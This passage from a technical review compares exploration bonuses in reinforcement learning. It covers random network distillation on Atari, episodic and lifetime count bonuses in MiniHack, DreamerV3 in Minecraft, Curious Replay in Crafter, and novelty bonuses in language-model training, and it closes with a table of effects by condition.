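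On Montezuma's Revenge, random network distillation scored almost seven times as much as ε-greedy exploration. The advantage did not carry over to the other hard games, and on Gravitar every bonus did clearly worse than ε-greedy. In the published scores for all 60 games, random network distillation scored higher than ε-greedy in 25, lower in 34 and the same in one, though many of these differences are small. NoisyNets scored higher than ε-greedy in 44 games.

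A bonus tuned on Montezuma's Revenge may make an agent explore too much in other games, so Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned random network distillation and a pseudo-count bonus on five easier games. Scores rose on those five, but neither method improved on the other easy games.

Longer training did not solve the bonuses' problems either. On Montezuma's Revenge, random network distillation averaged 2 points after 10 million frames, 2,790 after 50 million and 5,189 after 100 million, but gained only 10 more by 200 million. When training continued to a billion frames, it was the only method to improve further on that game. Across the hard games, scores mostly levelled off and sometimes fell.

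A bonus may add less to Rainbow than to a weaker learner partly because Rainbow already makes good use of rare discoveries. It trains more often on stored transitions whose values it predicted badly, so it can learn from an unusual reward without needing a bonus to make it return repeatedly.

*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* tested a prediction-error bonus with a simpler form of neural Q-learning on 14 games. It reports much faster learning than ε-greedy exploration on some games but a lower score on Q*bert, where a sudden change in the game's appearance disrupted the predictor, which then gave almost every state the same bonus.

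The Atari comparison may also understate what random network distillation can do. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, that they had used only the bonus and left out other techniques that were critical to the method's published score. That score also took 1.97 billion frames. The results therefore suggest that adding the bonus to a good agent won't necessarily improve it, but they do not rule out larger gains from an agent designed around the bonus. The later comparison by Chen and colleagues supports the same cautious reading, since a single bonus weight gave no overall advantage across 61 Atari games.

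An exploration bonus does not always help when rewards are sparse. Wahab and colleagues tested a version of Mountain Car that gives a reward only at the top of the hill. Agents with random network distillation failed to learn it over 30 runs of 50,000 steps. The same bonus was competitive in Puddle World, where penalties along the way give the agent more information. Agents needed a bonus more in Mountain Car, but random network distillation rewards novel states only after the agent has reached them.

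### New maps in every episode

Montezuma's Revenge has the same map in every episode, so a room explored in one episode is still familiar in the next. In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) tested how count bonuses perform when the map changes between episodes. They compared an episodic bonus with a lifetime bonus, which depends on everything the agent has experienced.

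Their first task came from MiniHack. The agent had to cross six rooms to a goal without touching walls of lava, and it received a reward only at the goal. Both bonuses counted the agent's positions. The researchers varied the number of maps from which each episode drew and averaged the task reward over five runs:

| Number of maps | Lifetime bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
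| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

Without a bonus, the agent earned almost nothing. The lifetime bonus failed when there were many maps because the goal's location changed from map to map. An agent that had often visited the top left corner on earlier maps had used up the bonus for going there, even if the goal was now in that corner. The episodic bonus encouraged the agent to search each new map as widely as possible.

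An episodic bonus has the opposite weakness when the map stays the same but is too large to search in one episode. Suppose there are ten corridors, each takes a whole episode to explore, and only one leads to a reward. Every corridor offers the same episodic bonus, so the agent may choose the same wrong one every time. If it settles on a corridor at random, its chance of success is one in ten. A lifetime bonus fades in the corridors the agent has tried, so the agent eventually tries the right one. On a fixed MiniHack map with dead ends, agents with the lifetime bonus earned 0.96 and those with the episodic bonus earned 0.10, with large differences between runs.

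The features an agent counts matter as much as the number of maps. When Henaff and colleagues counted the game's text messages instead of positions, an agent with the lifetime bonus earned 0.99 in the lava rooms with unlimited maps. A message that a door has opened means progress on every map, while the meaning of a position changes from map to map. A lifetime bonus can therefore work even when maps never repeat, if the features it uses have a similar value from one episode to the next.

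Multiplying the episodic and lifetime bonuses gave good results in all four settings tested, with rewards between 0.83 and 0.99. In a larger test on 16 MiniHack tasks, which combined E3B with various lifetime bonuses, multiplying worked better than adding. Multiplying E3B by random network distillation or NovelD significantly improved the median score over E3B alone. Adding can hide differences between lifetime bonuses when the episodic bonus is large. Suppose two states are both new in this episode, with an episodic bonus of 1, but their lifetime bonuses have fallen to 0.01 and 0.001. Their sums are almost the same, at 1.01 and 1.001, while their products are 0.01 and 0.001, which gives the agent a tenfold preference for the less familiar state.

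The same pattern appeared with images. In Habitat, a simulator of realistic houses, E3B explored well and random network distillation did poorly, while on Montezuma's Revenge the ranking reversed. The product of the two bonuses performed nearly as well as random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge but worse than E3B in Habitat. Each result came from three runs.

Like *Never Give Up*, this product rewards both kinds of novelty at once. However, Henaff and colleagues found that the episodic part of *Never Give Up* worked poorly in MiniHack. Their agents had no world model, so their results may differ from Keller's because of the features used to compute the bonus, the games, or the rest of the agent.

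MiniHack uses the rules of NetHack, but each task isolates a small part of the game. Success in six rooms is weak evidence of how an agent would perform in the full game, which can last tens of thousands of moves. Henaff and colleagues expect agents in NetHack and Minecraft to need both lifetime and episodic novelty, but leave open how best to combine them.

### Diamonds without a novelty bonus

DreamerV3's success in Minecraft is the best-known case of an agent solving a long task without a novelty bonus. Hafner and colleagues trained it without human recordings or a series of easier tasks to learn first. Several other algorithms reached the iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine a diamond, but only DreamerV3 obtained diamonds, and it did so reliably.

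Random variation in its actions did the exploring, guided by the task's rewards for 12 intermediate items. The actor maximises its expected return plus a small reward for keeping its choices random, with a weight η of 0.0003. If it had to choose once between two actions whose estimated returns differ by Δ, the best odds in favour of the better action would be

odds = e^(Δ/η)

The odds are only 1.4 to 1 when the difference is 0.0001, but 28 to 1 when it is 0.001. The actor therefore behaves almost at random where no action appears better than the others, and strongly favors an action once it leads to a reward.

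How much the actor explores depends on the scale of the returns, which differs widely between tasks. DreamerV3 divides large returns by the typical range of recent returns. If two actions differ by 0.002 in return and the range is 5, dividing reduces the difference to 0.0004 and the odds of choosing the better one from about 790 to 1 to about 4 to 1, so the actor keeps trying both. DreamerV3 leaves small returns unscaled so that the actor also keeps exploring when rewards are sparse and all returns are tiny. Scaling them up would magnify errors in the estimates and make the actor commit to one action too early.

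The intermediate rewards make this modest form of exploration sufficient. With a discount factor of 0.997, the reward for an item 300 time steps away keeps 41% of its value, so the agent can learn to return to the point where the next item is within reach. It then only has to discover how to get that item through random actions, not the whole route to the diamond. The world model also helps, because the actor can practise each new discovery many times in imagination.

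DreamerV3 also starts without the optimism of algorithms such as R-MAX. Its reward predictor and critic initially output zero, because random starting values could produce large imaginary rewards and delay learning.

The Minecraft result shows that a novelty bonus is unnecessary when the task supplies a good sequence of rewards and the agent can learn efficiently from them. A bonus might still have helped, since the study did not compare the same agent with and without one. The sequence of rewards was not enough by itself, because the other algorithms did not get beyond the iron pickaxe.

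Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people playing the game, so it could rely on exploration they had already done. Hafner and colleagues first trained it to imitate the players, and during the test a series of prompts directed it through the intermediate tasks that lead to a diamond.

### Choosing training data by novelty

Novelty can also help an agent without changing its rewards. In Crafter, the original version of the game that Keller used, Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, used novelty to decide which stored experiences the world model should train on. Dreamer normally picks them uniformly at random. Curious Replay gives each experience i the priority

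p = c β^v + (L + ε)^α

where v is the number of times the agent has already trained on it and L is the world model's latest error on it. The researchers set c to 10,000 and both β and α to 0.7, with a very small ε. The first term starts at 10,000, falls to 282 after ten uses and to 8 after twenty. An error of 100 contributes about 25, so the agent first trains repeatedly on everything new and later concentrates on what its model still predicts badly.

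The Crafter score combines the success rates for all the achievements, and people score about 50%. Over ten runs per method, DreamerV3 scored 14.5% with uniform replay and 19.4% with Curious Replay. Replay based on errors in the value estimates, the method that Rainbow uses, scored 17.0%. Curious Replay scored 16.2% with only its count term and 17.3% with only its error term, so both contributed.

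The improvement seems to come from learning faster about each new stage of the game. Kauvar and colleagues found that the agent trained more often on experiences where it held a recently discovered resource, and then progressed sooner to the next achievement. In two of the ten runs it made an iron sword, which DreamerV3 with uniform replay never did.

An exploration bonus alone did badly on the same game. Plan2Explore, which sought ensemble disagreement and received no task reward, scored 2.2%, and Curious Replay raised this only to 2.7%. These scores show how rarely an agent completes a long chain of achievements when disagreement is its only reward. They measure what the agent achieved while exploring, so they are not comparable with Keller's results, which came from a task policy trained on the exploration data.

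A second experiment shows how poor use of the data can undermine a bonus. Plan2Explore explored an empty arena for 500,000 steps before a coloured ball appeared. It then saw the ball for tens of thousands of steps without learning to model it, and took about ten times as long to start interacting with it as when the ball was present from the start. Most of the stored observations were of the empty arena, so the model seldom trained on the new ones. With Curious Replay, the agent interacted with the ball within 50,000 steps, more than six times faster than without it.

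The method also helped when a change affected the task. Kauvar and colleagues restricted the movement of three simulated bodies and removed the restriction after 500,000 steps. By step 750,000, the second version of Dreamer had an average return of 121 with uniform replay and 508 with Curious Replay. However, Curious Replay can only speed up learning from data the agent has already collected. Unlike a recency bonus, it does not reward the agent for visiting a distant place that may have changed.

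With Curious Replay, unpredictable images can take up training time, but they do not make the agent stay in front of a television, as they can with a prediction-error bonus. On a walking task with a random background image at every step, Curious Replay did as well as uniform replay. Across 20 unchanged control tasks, DreamerV3 averaged 735 with Curious Replay and 740 without it. The older Dreamer's average fell from 716 to 644 with Curious Replay, and it did worse on several tasks, including some that required swinging up a pole.

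### Bonuses in language-model training

In 2025 and 2026, researchers also added count and curiosity bonuses to the reinforcement learning of language models, mostly with model-free methods. A language model working on a mathematics problem does not need to learn the dynamics of its text, because each action adds another token. The uncertainty is about which line of reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Long texts rarely repeat word for word, so a useful count has to apply to something coarser, such as the final answer. If 12 of 16 attempts end in one answer and the other four each end in a different one, a bonus of 1/√N for an answer reached N times gives 0.29 to the common answer and 1 to each rare one. A curiosity bonus can instead reward surprising responses, but incoherent text is surprising too. Such a bonus therefore needs a reliable check on the answer, and its success would be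 only weak evidence about whether agents should use world models to plan towards novelty.

### Observed effects by condition

The studies below used different agents, amounts of experience and measures of success, so the sizes of their effects are not directly comparable.

| Condition | Observed effect | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward, same game every episode | Large gain on Montezuma's Revenge, little or none on other hard Atari games | Ali Taïga and colleagues |
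| Frequent reward | Mixed results, with no general gain over ε-greedy exploration | Ali Taïga and colleagues |
| Rewards for intermediate steps | Diamonds in Minecraft without a novelty bonus | Hafner and colleagues |
| Permanent noise | Prediction error kept the agent in the noisy half of a grid | Bhaskara and Wang |
| Noise mixed with slow change | Rewarding changes in the estimates worked if the learners adjusted their own step sizes | Linke and colleagues |
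| Same map every episode | Lifetime bonus reliable, episodic bonus inconsistent | Henaff and colleagues |
| New map every episode, with novelty measured by position | Episodic bonus successful, lifetime bonus useless | Henaff and colleagues |
| A new object after long exploration | Disagreement bonus slow to respond until the model trained more on new data | Kauvar and colleagues |
| Sudden changes to the whole world | Prediction-error bonus helped a model-free agent adapt | Steinparz and colleagues |
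| Reward-free pretraining for control tasks | Many bonuses matched training on the task | Keller and colleagues |
| Reward-free pretraining in Craftax | Best method reached 51% of the task-trained score, and many did no better than random actions | Keller and colleagues |
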